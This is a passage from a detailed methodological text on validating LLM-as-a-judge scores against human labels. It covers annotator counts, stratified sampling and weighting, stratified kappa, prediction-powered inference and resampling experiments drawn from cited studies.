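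Evidence from machine translation fits this calculation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected three professional translators' ratings of 181 documents, which 15 systems had translated from English into German and 13 into Chinese. They used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and checked how often a repeat study put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. Rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

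Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also helped, because no system could then gain from being assigned a more lenient rater. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that they studied only the ranking of systems. With less careful crowd workers, each item might need more ratings.

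A validation study with one rating per item also can't measure whether people agree with one another. A compromise is to have a second person label part of the sample, as Alnasser and colleagues did with 100 of their 320 responses. The overlap itself needs to be large enough, because the table of margins applies to agreement between two people as well as to agreement between a person and a judge.

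Few studies justify both their number of items and their number of annotators. *SHOE* (Noack, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does so for a measure of how close in meaning two descriptions of a person's action are, such as "lean on couch" and "sit on couch". Five annotators rated 500 pairs from 0 to 4. The measure's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.799, with an interval from 0.765 to 0.829. With 50 pairs and the same correlation, the interval would have been much wider, from about 0.67 to 0.88.

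The case for five annotators is weaker. Ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the average of five has a standard error of 0.76 / √5, or 0.34. Two averages must therefore differ by almost a full point before the difference clearly exceeds this noise, though Noack and colleagues consider this precision enough to detect meaningful differences between items. Five ratings per pair are enough for a correlation over 500 pairs but less adequate for comparing individual pairs.

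### Why some simulations call for dozens of annotators

Other simulations seem to contradict the advice to collect one rating per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are often too few. They fitted statistical models to seven sets of human ratings and used the models to simulate a large crowd and two AI systems. System A's responses followed the same distribution as people's, and system B's were slightly distorted, so a good test should find that A is better.

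The main measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference, or 25,000 ratings in all. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than rating more items.

Random errors above and below the truth don't cancel in absolute error as they do in a plain average. Suppose individual responses to an item have a standard deviation of 1, system A's responses are right on average, and system B's are 0.2 too high on average. With three human ratings and three responses from each system per item, A's expected error is 0.65 and B's is 0.67, so noise almost hides the difference. With 100 of each per item, the errors are 0.11 and 0.21. Adding items makes the estimates of these errors more precise but doesn't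 widen the gap between them.

A different measure can reverse this advice. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which A came closer to the human ratings than B, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. A small change in either system's error often leaves the same system closer, so extra ratings change the result for few items.

These simulations treated every rating as independent, as if each came from a different person. Real annotators rate many items, and a strict annotator is strict on most of them. If the same K people rate every item, the effect of their strictness shrinks only as K grows, however many items they rate.

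In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked each rater across items. One of their data sets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety. Another contains social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. They resampled both data sets in two ways, first drawing raters separately for each item and then keeping the same raters across items. System B was a copy of system A with 30 percent of its responses randomly changed.

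The table shows the smallest budget of human ratings that detected the difference, and the best way to divide it:

| Data and measure | Separate raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings: 25 items × 40 | 1,000 ratings: 10 items × 100 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings: about 55 items × 9 | 1,000 ratings: 50 items × 20 |
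| DICES, accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 ratings: 125 items × 40 | 5,000 ratings: 125 items × 40 |
| Toxicity, accuracy of the most common label | 500 ratings: 500 items × 1 | 2,500 ratings: 2,500 items × 1 |

For mean absolute error, tracking raters raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxicity. The increase makes sense, but the exact numbers depend on the simulation's settings and data. The simulations tried no more than 100 ratings per item, so the best number for DICES could be higher. When the team changed 20 percent of B's responses instead of 30, the best number rose only from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on toxicity. The toxicity data contain just five real ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same few opinions. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that resampling from small groups of raters is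 a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

These figures far exceed the usual three annotators because the simulations compare two similar systems by how closely each reproduces the whole spread of human opinion. If 30 percent of people find a conversation unsafe, a good system should reproduce that 30 percent, and three ratings can't distinguish 30 percent from 50. A validation study with a merged reference usually needs only the majority label. On the toxicity data, one rating per comment worked best for measuring accuracy on the most common label. DICES needed 40 ratings per item even for that measure, which suggests that contested judgements can require large panels whatever the aim.

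For the chatbot group, the choice is between more precise estimates and more accurate labels. Suppose it can afford 600 ratings, each student is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The table gives the margin if kappa comes out at 0.60 with balanced labels:

| Design | Merged labels that are right | Margin for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 600 answers, 1 student each | 80.0% | ±0.06 |
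| 200 answers, 3 students each | 89.6% | ±0.11 |
| 120 answers, 5 students each | 94.2% | ±0.14 |
| 40 answers, 15 students each | 99.6% | ±0.25 |

Having one student rate each answer gives a precise estimate of the judge's agreement with rather unreliable labels. Using fifteen students per answer makes the labels nearly perfect but leaves too few answers to estimate the judge's agreement precisely. Three or five students per answer is a reasonable compromise. If students made the same mistakes, adding more of them per answer would improve the labels less, which would strengthen the case for labelling more answers.

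## How stratified samples are drawn, weighted and combined with the judge's scores

In a simple random sample, most labels go to whatever is common in the pool. If the judge flags one chatbot answer in ten as unacceptable, 100 randomly chosen answers will include only about ten flagged ones. In stratified sampling, the group divides the pool into non-overlapping strata, such as flagged and passed answers, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. The sample then has a different mix of answers from the pool, so the group has to weight the labels to estimate results for the whole pool.

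### Choosing the strata

The group can define strata by any feature it knows for every item before labelling starts, such as the topic, the length of the answer or the system that wrote it. Strata help most when the items in each are similar in what the group wants to measure. The judge's own label is often a good choice, because judges tend to be wrong more often about some labels than others. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, had three language models label how relevant documents were to search queries, then tested which features predicted the models' mistakes. The label was the best single predictor for every model and every collection of documents, ahead of the probability the model had assigned to that label.

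Makers of land-cover maps have long had the same problem. Software assigns each patch of a satellite image to a class such as forest, and people check a sample of patches on the ground or in aerial photographs. *Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) explains that stratifying by the map's classes guarantees enough checks of the rare ones. However, the strata are based on one version of the map. Likewise, if the chatbot group rewrites the judge's prompt, the old strata and weights remain valid but no longer match the new labels.

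Every item also needs a known, non-zero chance of selection. No weighting can correct for leaving out answers that look hard to rate. Stehman and Czaplewski point out that accuracy checks restricted to uniform areas of land usually give optimistic results. Hand-picked items, such as the papers students chose for DeepScholar-Bench, have a related problem because their chances of selection are unknown.

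### A worked example

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 answers. The judge flags 100 as unacceptable and passes the other 900. If the students labelled the whole pool, they would find the judge right on 70 percent of the flagged answers and 98 percent of the passed ones:

| | Reference: not acceptable | Reference: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Judge: passed | 18 | 882 | 900 |
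| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The students actually label 50 flagged and 50 passed answers. Say the sample happens to mirror each stratum perfectly, so the judge is right on 35 of the flagged answers and 49 of the passed ones. Even then, calculating the usual figures from the 100 labels gives wrong results for the pool:

| Measure | Whole pool | Sample, unweighted | Sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
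| Raw agreement | 95.2% | 84% | 95.2% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Unacceptable answers caught | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 3.3% | 23% | 3.3% |
| Flags that are right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Answers that are unacceptable | 8.8% | 36% | 8.8% |

Flagged answers make up a tenth of the pool but half of the sample. The judge is wrong more often about flagged answers, so its agreement looks too low without weighting. Its detection rate looks too high because the sample contains half of the 70 unacceptable answers it caught but only one of the 18 it missed. The share of flags that are correct needs no weighting because it uses only the flagged stratum.

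An item's sampling weight is the size of its stratum divided by the number of items labelled in that stratum. Each flagged answer in the sample stands for 100 / 50 = 2 answers in the pool, and each passed answer stands for 900 / 50 = 18. Multiplying the sample's counts by these weights gives 35 × 2 = 70, 15 × 2 = 30, 1 × 18 = 18 and 49 × 18 = 882, which restores the first table. Every measure can then be computed from the restored counts.

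Stehman and Czaplewski recommend the same procedure for maps and warn against applying simple-random formulas to a sample with equal numbers from each stratum. A larger sample doesn't correct the error, since the unweighted agreement would still be about 84 percent with 100 flagged and 100 passed answers. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it either. The Wilson interval for 84 out of 100 runs from 76 to 90 percent, which excludes the true 95.2 percent. The unweighted figures from the four stratified studies described earlier could likewise be too high or too low as estimates for their pools.

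### Dividing the labels among strata

For anything that is an average over items, including raw agreement, the weighted estimate and its variance are

weighted mean = sum over strata of W × m

variance = sum over strata of W² × s² / n

where W is the stratum's share of the pool, m is the average in the stratum's sample, s² is the variance of single items in the stratum, and n is the number labelled there. In the example, agreement is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.952. Its variance is 0.1² × 0.21 / 50 + 0.9² × 0.0196 / 50 = 0.00036, which gives a 95 percent margin of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passed answers. The judge is nearly always right about them, but they are 90 percent of the pool.

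The group can multiply each stratum's term by the share of the stratum that nobody labelled, which lowers the margin to about 3.5 points here because the students labelled half of the flagged answers. s² has to measure spread around the stratum's own average. Merlo and colleagues' formula for the average size of the judge's error does not subtract this average, so it would give an s² of about 0.3 instead of 0.21 for the flagged answers.

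There are three common rules for dividing the labels among strata. Proportional allocation labels the same fraction of every stratum, so all items have equal weight and ordinary averages are correct. Equal allocation labels the same number of items in each stratum. Neyman allocation makes the number of labels proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, which gives the smallest possible variance for a weighted mean. For the 100 flagged answers, which people split 70 to 30, the standard deviation is 0.46. For the 900 passed answers, which they split 2 to 98, it is 0.14. Multiplying each size by its standard deviation gives 46 and 126, so out of 100 labels about 27 go to flagged answers and 73 to passed ones.

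The table gives approximate 95 percent margins for each rule, treating the pool as large:

| Allocation | Flagged / passed | Agreement (95.2%) | Kappa (0.72) | Flags that are right (70%) | Unacceptable answers caught (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 / 90 | ±3.9 points | ±0.24 | ±28 points | ±24 points |
| Equal | 50 / 50 | ±3.7 points | ±0.18 | ±13 points | ±32 points |
| Neyman | 27 / 73 | ±3.4 points | ±0.18 | ±17 points | ±26 points |

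A simple random sample of 100 would have a margin of 4.2 points on agreement, so stratifying improves that estimate only modestly under any of the three allocation rules. The rules differ more on the other two measures, which favour opposite allocations. Estimating how often a flag is right requires labels on flagged answers, while estimating how many unacceptable answers the judge misses requires labels on passed answers, where the misses are. Equal allocation, a popular way to include rare cases, is the worst of the three for estimating the detection rate. Stehman and Czaplewski generally favour simple designs that serve several purposes adequately, which seems right for a validation sample that other people will reuse.

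Neyman allocation also requires each stratum's standard deviation, which the group doesn't know until people have labelled some items. A small pilot can supply rough values. A poor guess makes the weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided every stratum gets some labels.

A group that has already drawn a simple random sample can still use the judge's labels by sorting the sample into flagged and passed answers and weighting each part to its known share of the pool. According to Stehman and Czaplewski, this poststratification usually cuts the standard error of a map's overall accuracy by 3 to 10 percent. In the chatbot example, it would lower the margin on agreement from 4.2 to about 3.9 points without extra labelling.

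### Why kappa needs its own estimator

Averaging the kappas of separate strata can give a result far from the pooled kappa, because kappa is not an average over items. Among the flagged answers, the judge used only one label, so chance agreement equals raw agreement, at 70 percent, and kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 among the passed answers. Any weighted average of the two is therefore 0, while the pooled kappa is 0.72.

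Stehman published an estimator for this situation in 1996, which Yilmaz and Aktaş Altunay (2020) describe in *Inter-Rater Agreement under Stratified Random Sampling Scheme*. It applies when the strata are one rater's labels:

κ = (N × D − C) / (N² − C)

N is the number of items in the pool, and D is the estimated number on which the judge and the reference agree. C is the sum, over all labels, of the number of items the judge gave that label multiplied by the estimated number people would give it. In the example, N is 1,000, D is 952 and C is 100 × 88 + 900 × 912 = 829,600. Kappa is then (952,000 − 829,600) / (1,000,000 − 829,600), or 0.72.

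The estimator treats the judge's totals of 100 and 900 as exact, because the judge labelled the whole pool, and the human totals of 88 and 912 as estimates from the sample. This makes little difference to kappa but matters for its interval. Czaplewski (1994), in *Variance approximations for assessments of classification accuracy*, noted that the published variance formulas assumed simple random sampling, and derived others that cover stratified samples. On the unweighted sample, the planning formula from the previous section gives a margin of 0.14 around the wrong kappa of 0.68. The stratified margin is 0.18 around a kappa of 0.72.

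Merlo and colleagues know of no stratified estimator of kappa for strata other than the judge's labels. The group can still get a point estimate easily by adding up the sampling weights in each cell of the table and calculating kappa from the totals. Costa's R function *stehman2014* builds such a weighted table when strata and labels differ, and gives standard errors for overall accuracy and for each label. The group could get an interval around kappa by bootstrapping, with items resampled within each stratum.

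### What goes wrong in small strata

The worked example used a sample that mirrored the pool. Real samples vary, and changing one label in the passed stratum changes the estimate by 18 answers. If the 50 passed answers include no misses, the estimated detection rate is 100 percent. One miss lowers it to 80 percent, two to 66 percent, and three to 56 percent.

About 36 percent of such samples would include no misses. The estimated variance of the passed stratum would then be zero, as if the judge were known to be right about all 900 answers. With 35 of the 50 flags correct, the estimated agreement would be 97 percent, with an interval from 95.7 to 98.3 that excludes the true value. A common fix is to add one imaginary agreement and one disagreement to each stratum before calculating its variance.

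Variance estimates become less reliable as the number of labels in a stratum shrinks. With two yes-or-no labels, the estimated variance is either 0 or 0.5, although the true variance can't exceed 0.25. With one label, it can't be estimated. Splitting the pool by topic, source model and judge's label can produce dozens of strata with one or two labels each, which are usually better merged. Stratifying can also make kappa harder to estimate when the strata are very uneven in size. Merlo and colleagues needed more labels with stratified sampling than with simple random sampling when one stratum held over 85 percent of the items.

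### Correcting the judge's totals

The same sample can be used to correct the judge's count of unacceptable answers. The judge flagged 10 percent of the pool, but 8.8 percent is unacceptable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The judge's flags consist of unacceptable answers it caught and acceptable answers it flagged by mistake:

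flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the weighted rates from the example, this is (0.100 − 0.033) / (0.795 − 0.033) = 0.088, which is correct. With the unweighted rates, it is (0.100 − 0.234) / (0.972 − 0.234) = −0.18. Stratifying by the judge's label without applying the weights can therefore give an impossible negative rate or, with less extreme numbers, a plausible but wrong one.

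A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones, the denominator is 0.6, and dividing by it makes the error 1.67 times as large. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Its raw score overstated accuracy when the true figure was below 75 percent and understated it when the figure was above. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, whereas their corrected interval, which uses the repair for small counts described above, did so about 95 percent of the time. They also corrected the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, using people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons as the human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were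 wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide human labels between truly correct and truly incorrect answers to make the interval as short as possible. This division is hard to carry out because no one knows whether an answer is correct until someone has rated it.

The main advantage of their method is that it can carry over to a new pool. Suppose that next term 20 percent of the chatbot's answers are unacceptable and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The judge will flag 18.5 percent, and the formula will recover the correct 20 percent from that figure and the old rates. Assuming instead that 70 percent of flags and 2 percent of passes are still unacceptable would give 14.6 percent, and subtracting the old overcount of 1.2 points would give 17.3 percent. But a new version of the chatbot may make subtler mistakes that the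 judge catches less often. The formula would then be wrong too, and only fresh labels from the new pool would reveal this.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the labels do come from the same pool, there is a more direct method. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over the whole pool and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the sample. If the judge flagged 11 of 100 randomly chosen answers and the students rejected 9, the judge overcounts by 2 points, and its 10 percent for the pool becomes 8. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give its variance as

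variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n

where N is the number of items with only a judge's score and n is the number with both. Since N is usually large, the second term dominates. A judge whose errors vary a lot can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The refined version therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a tuning factor, which falls to zero if the judge is useless.

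For the chatbot pool, the table shows roughly how precisely 100 human labels would measure the share of unacceptable answers:

| Method | Sample | 95% margin around 8.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Random | ±5.6 points |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Random | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | Random | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | Random | ±3.9 points |
| Weighted mean, Neyman allocation | Stratified by judge's label | ±3.4 points |

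Here, correcting the judge's scores for its detection and false-alarm rates barely improves on using the human labels alone. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is right on 90 percent of both correct and incorrect answers makes the correction better than human labels alone only when the true share of correct answers is between 17 and 83 percent.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, correct the judge's scores separately in each stratum and take the weighted sum of the resulting estimates. This helps when the judge errs differently on different kinds of item. For example, if it scores long answers a point too high and short answers a point too low, the errors look like noise across the whole pool, and ordinary prediction-powered inference gains little from the judge. Stratifying by length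 makes the error constant within each stratum and easy to remove. Fisch and colleagues proved that with proportional allocation and the same tuning, stratifying never widens the interval in large samples.

One version of Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation of the judge's error instead of that of the human rating. It estimates this before any human labelling, from the judge's stated probabilities for each label. If those probabilities are bad, some labels are wasted, but the large-sample guarantee still holds. On one set of summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone.

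If the judge gives only yes-or-no labels and the strata are those labels, the stratified method reduces to the weighted mean from the worked example, because the judge's score is the same for every item in a stratum and adds no further information. Fisch and colleagues used judges that output probabilities, which still vary within a stratum.

### How many human ratings the judge can replace

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns this reasoning into a planning formula. In its two-stage design, the judge rates N items and people rate a random n of them. Let T be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. The paper's variance equation can be solved for n:

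n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / T − R²)

With T = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, this is 600 / 9.3, or 65 human ratings after rounding up. With only 400 judge ratings, it would be 93. n can't fall below T × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge rates. If R² is 0, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

An R² of 0.70 is a demanding assumption. The judge in the worked example agrees with people on 95.2 percent of answers but explains only 52 percent of the variance in their labels. The chatbot group would therefore need 108 human ratings, with a pool of 1,000, to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. If a pilot study suggests an R² of 0.70 when the true value is 0.50, the planned 65 ratings give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. The paper recommends planning with a cautiously low R². The formula covers only one human rater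 and assumes that person's ratings are correct.

The paper then calculates how many fewer human ratings a group needs if it labels more heavily where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In one example, the judge explains 80 percent of the variance in one half of a 1,000-item pool and 30 percent in the other. The best design uses 94 ratings, 33 in the first half and 61 in the second, while a uniform sampling rate would need about 102 for the same precision. The reduction reached 12.9 percent in the most favourable case, where the judge explained 80 and 10 percent of the variance in the two halves, but barely exceeded 2 percent with 60 and 30. A bad division adds far more ratings than a good one removes. In the example, 150 ratings in the first half and 45 in the second, 195 in total, give the same precision as the best 94.

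These savings are small partly because the formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata. In the worked example they don't, and Neyman allocation needs about 24 percent fewer labels than proportional allocation for the same precision. Unequal allocation is therefore worthwhile mainly when ratings vary much more in one stratum than in another.

### The limit on what any correction can save

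Dorner and colleagues proved an upper limit on these savings for yes-or-no scores. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, no unbiased method that uses only the scores of a random sample can make n human labels worth more than n / (1 − r²) labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the judge has scored enough items.

They then showed that r² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with people is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are bad and the judge misgrades 10 of the 100. If the judge catches every bad answer, its 10 mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its 20 flags are wrong. Each human label is then worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five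 bad answers and raises five false alarms, each label is worth only about 1.25.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels. If 88 percent of answers are acceptable, a judge that rejects 12 percent of them at random will agree with people on 79 percent and get the overall acceptance rate right on average, but its labels don't help identify which answers are bad. Agreement also limits the judge's bias only loosely, because all of its errors can run in one direction. At 95 percent agreement, two models would have to differ by more than 10 points before the judge's uncorrected scores could be trusted to rank them correctly.

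Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024 and earlier, on a multiple-choice knowledge exam and on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the exam, it was often far below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm labels raised the gain somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it assessed.

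The limit of two doesn't hold where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. This happens in the worked example, where the judge agrees with people on 95.2 percent of answers, 91.2 percent of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, and each human label is worth about 2.08 labels. Stratified sampling can also do somewhat better than the limit for random samples. In the experiments of Dorner and colleagues, however, adding a judge's scores to an already stratified sample rarely more than doubled the value of the labels when testing a leading model.

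## Experiments that redraw samples from fully labelled data

Sampling theory predicts how much stratification helps when the strata are good and the sample is large, but a research group can't be sure of either in advance. Researchers can test a sampling plan by running it many times on a data set in which people have already labelled every item:

1. Calculate the full answer, such as the judge's kappa on the whole pool, from all the human labels.
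2. Hide the human labels and run the plan with only the judge's labels or scores.
3. Reveal the human labels of the items the plan selects, and calculate an estimate and its interval from them.
4. Repeat with new random draws, and compare the estimates with the full answer.

Repeating the draw many times shows how far the estimates tend to miss, in which direction, and how often the 95 percent intervals contain the full answer. The usual summary is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the full answer. In a large pool, halving this error improves the estimate as much as doubling the number of labels would.

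Researchers can also apply two formulas to the same revealed labels, or apply one formula to the labels from two plans. This separates the benefit of choosing better items from the benefit of using the labels better.

### Checking judges of search results

Merlo and colleagues used this design to find how many human labels are needed to check language models that judge search results. The data came from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. People had graded the relevance of roughly 10,000 query-document pairs on a four-step scale in the Deep Learning collections of 2019 and 2020. The team also took about 15,000 pairs, graded on a three-step scale, from a third collection, Robust 2004. Three open language models, Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 30B, graded all the pairs.

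The team then revealed human grades one at a time, recalculating the 95 percent interval after each one and stopping when the margin fell to 0.05. This way, a group doesn't have to guess its sample size in advance. The baseline was simple random sampling, which the team had studied a year earlier in *A Cost-Effective Framework to Evaluate LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025). In that study, they found that checking 16 percent of a model's grades was enough, but that percentage applies only to pools of similar size.

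The table shows the average number of labels before stopping, both for the judge's mean absolute error against the human grades and for kappa. The stratified plan used one stratum for each grade the judge gave and sampled the strata in proportion to their size.

| Collection | Judge | Mean absolute error: random | Mean absolute error: stratified | Kappa: random | Kappa: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
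| Deep Learning 2019 | Mistral | 1,016 | 794 | 368 | 362 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Llama | 1,420 | 1,008 | 420 | 335 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Qwen | 1,152 | 855 | 463 | 428 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Mistral | 1,171 | 639 | 396 | 336 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Llama | 1,534 | 748 | 429 | 363 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Qwen | 1,175 | 642 | 518 | 438 |
| Robust 2004 | Mistral | 451 | 337 | 1,298 | 1,782 |
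| Robust 2004 | Llama | 1,045 | 246 | 956 | 1,282 |
| Robust 2004 | Qwen | 824 | 257 | 950 | 1,512 |

For mean absolute error, stratification reduced the number of labels in every case. The savings in the table range from 22 to 76 percent. When the team merged the four grades into two strata, the smallest saving was 12 percent.

Stratification saved the most labels where the judge's grade best predicted whether the judge was wrong. The team measured this predictive strength on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.62 for Llama on Robust 2004, where stratification saved 76 percent of the labels, and 0.21 for Mistral on the same collection, where it saved 25 percent. A group can't calculate this measure before it has human labels.

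Adding the probability that the judge assigned to its own grade raised the largest reduction in labels to 86 percent, with Qwen on Robust 2004 needing 115 labels instead of 824. This was the best result from trying two to eight strata, and the other choices needed between 127 and 302 labels. A group labelling new data can try only one number of strata and doesn't know beforehand which is best. Some groupings also saved no labels. When the team formed two strata from the judge's grade and its perplexity, a measure of how predictable its output was under the model's own probabilities, Mistral on Deep Learning 2019 needed slightly more labels than under random sampling.

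The variance formula printed in the paper doesn't subtract each stratum's average error, and it can't have produced the published figures. With that formula, Mistral on Deep Learning 2019 would have needed at least 1,267 labels instead of 794.

### Why kappa gained less

For kappa, stratification required 2 to 20 percent fewer labels than random sampling on the two Deep Learning collections, but 34 to 59 percent more on Robust 2004. The judges had graded over 85 percent of the Robust 2004 pairs as irrelevant. The team suspects this was partly because it had shortened the documents. Proportional sampling therefore took most labels from one stratum, while Stehman's estimator needs a reasonable number from each.

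The extra labels didn't make the estimates more accurate either. Qwen's true kappa on Robust 2004 was 0.211, but the stratified estimates averaged 0.130, while the random ones averaged 0.217. The stratified estimates were 0.081 too low on average, which is more than the margin of 0.05, so at least some of the intervals excluded the true value, and probably most did. Merlo and colleagues explain the extra labels but not this error. Until someone explains it, a group whose judge gives nearly every item the same label should use a random sample to estimate kappa.

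Merlo and colleagues ran each plan only ten times, which is enough to reveal large savings but not to test the intervals. If a plan's intervals contained the true value only 85 percent of the time, all ten would still contain it about one time in five. Such a test is important because the stopping rule is most likely to end sampling when the labels so far happen to vary too little, which makes the interval too narrow.

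### Score bands or a correction

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate people's average rating of an AI system with fewer human labels by using a judge's scores. Their first three data sets contain human preferences between pairs of replies: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. Two judges, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, estimated how likely people were to prefer a given reply. An additional comparison within Chatbot Arena brought the number of preference tests to eight.

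The fourth data set, AttributedQA, contains the answers of 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the evidence cited in each answer supported it, and an existing automatic checker had scored the same answers. In the main experiments, a plan could reveal a quarter of a pool's human labels, and most comparisons of correction formulas used 10,000 draws.

The simplest plan sorts the items by the judge's score, divides them into ten equal bands, labels the same fraction of each band and takes the weighted average of the human labels. Compared with a plan that ignored the scores, this lowered the mean squared error by 7 to 38 percent in the preference tests. The reductions were generally larger on AttributedQA, at 32 percent for one system and 66 percent for another. They disappeared when the team shuffled the scores among the items, so they came from the information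 in the scores and not just from dividing the items into bands.

Liu and colleagues then added a linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference. Even at its ideal strength, calculated from the complete human labels that a real study wouldn't have, the correction removed only 1.00 to 5.27 percent of the remaining error. When they estimated a shared strength from the sampled labels instead, the error rose by 0.2 to 1 percent in all eight preference tests. On AttributedQA, the result ranged from 3 percent less error to 1 percent more.

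Without the score bands, similar corrections reduced the error by 5 to 38 percent in the preference tests. Bands and corrections therefore mostly use the same information. Items within a band have similar scores, so the scores can explain little of the variation that remains. A correction compared only with plain random sampling may seem responsible for a gain that ten bands would have provided without any fitting.

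The same caution applies to methods that pick individual items for labelling. One of these, RobustASI, concentrates on items where the judge seems uncertain. For 18 of the 19 systems on AttributedQA, it beat a version of itself that picked items evenly, but it beat the ten-band plan for only four. It also controls how many labels it uses only on average, and exceeded the budget of 250 labels in about 48 percent of runs.

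### When a confident judge misdirects the labels

Liu and colleagues also tried a form of Neyman allocation, in which they predicted the variation in human ratings from the judge's probabilities, as Fisch and colleagues had done. This gave more labels to bands with scores near 0.5 and fewer to those near 0 or 1. Compared with proportional sampling from the same bands, it reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The effects ranged from 49.5 percent less error to 71.7 percent more.

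The best result came from the system RTR-2. In each of its five lowest bands, people had given every answer the same label, so a few labels per band were enough and the rest were more useful in other bands.

The worst result came from the system Post + reranking. The checker scored the answers in the top band close to 1, which implied that people would accept nearly all of them, but people accepted only 77 percent. The plan cut this band's labels from 25 to five. A band average based on n of its 100 answers has a variance proportional to 1/n − 1/100, which is 0.03 for 25 labels and 0.19 for five. The band therefore contributed more than six times as much variance as before, and moving the 20 labels to other bands reduced the variance there by much less.

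A judge that ranks answers well can still cause this problem if human ratings don't vary where its scores suggest they do. Overconfidence was common in these data. Making the predicted probabilities more extreme before dividing up the labels raised the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme lowered it in 20. Unless earlier human labels show that a judge's confidence is a good guide, labelling the same fraction of every band is safer.

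### Using a pilot to find the variation

A group can instead use some of its labels in a pilot to estimate the variation directly. On AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues used 50 of the 250 labels this way and divided the rest according to how much the human labels in each band varied around the automatic scores. They then averaged all the labels in each band. For all 19 systems, this gave a larger error than dividing the labels by the checker's confidence, probably because about five pilot labels per band give a poor estimate of the variation.

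When the team set each band's share halfway between the pilot's suggestion and the confidence-based share, the error was lower than with confidence alone for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4 percent. But it was lower in only one of the eight preference tests.

The compromise also made the intervals less reliable. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true average in 88 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the system, compared with 94 to 95 percent when the division used confidence alone and 75 to 91 percent when it relied entirely on the pilot.

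The first cause was bias. If a band's pilot labels happen to vary little, the band receives few further labels, so the unrepresentative pilot labels keep a large weight in the band's average. This shifted some estimates by up to 1.8 percentage points. The second cause was unstable interval widths. With a different way of combining the labels, which avoids the bias, the estimated variance was right on average but usually too small. Its median was 55 to 75 percent of the true value, and occasional very large values raised the average. Such intervals are too narrow in most studies and far too wide in a few.

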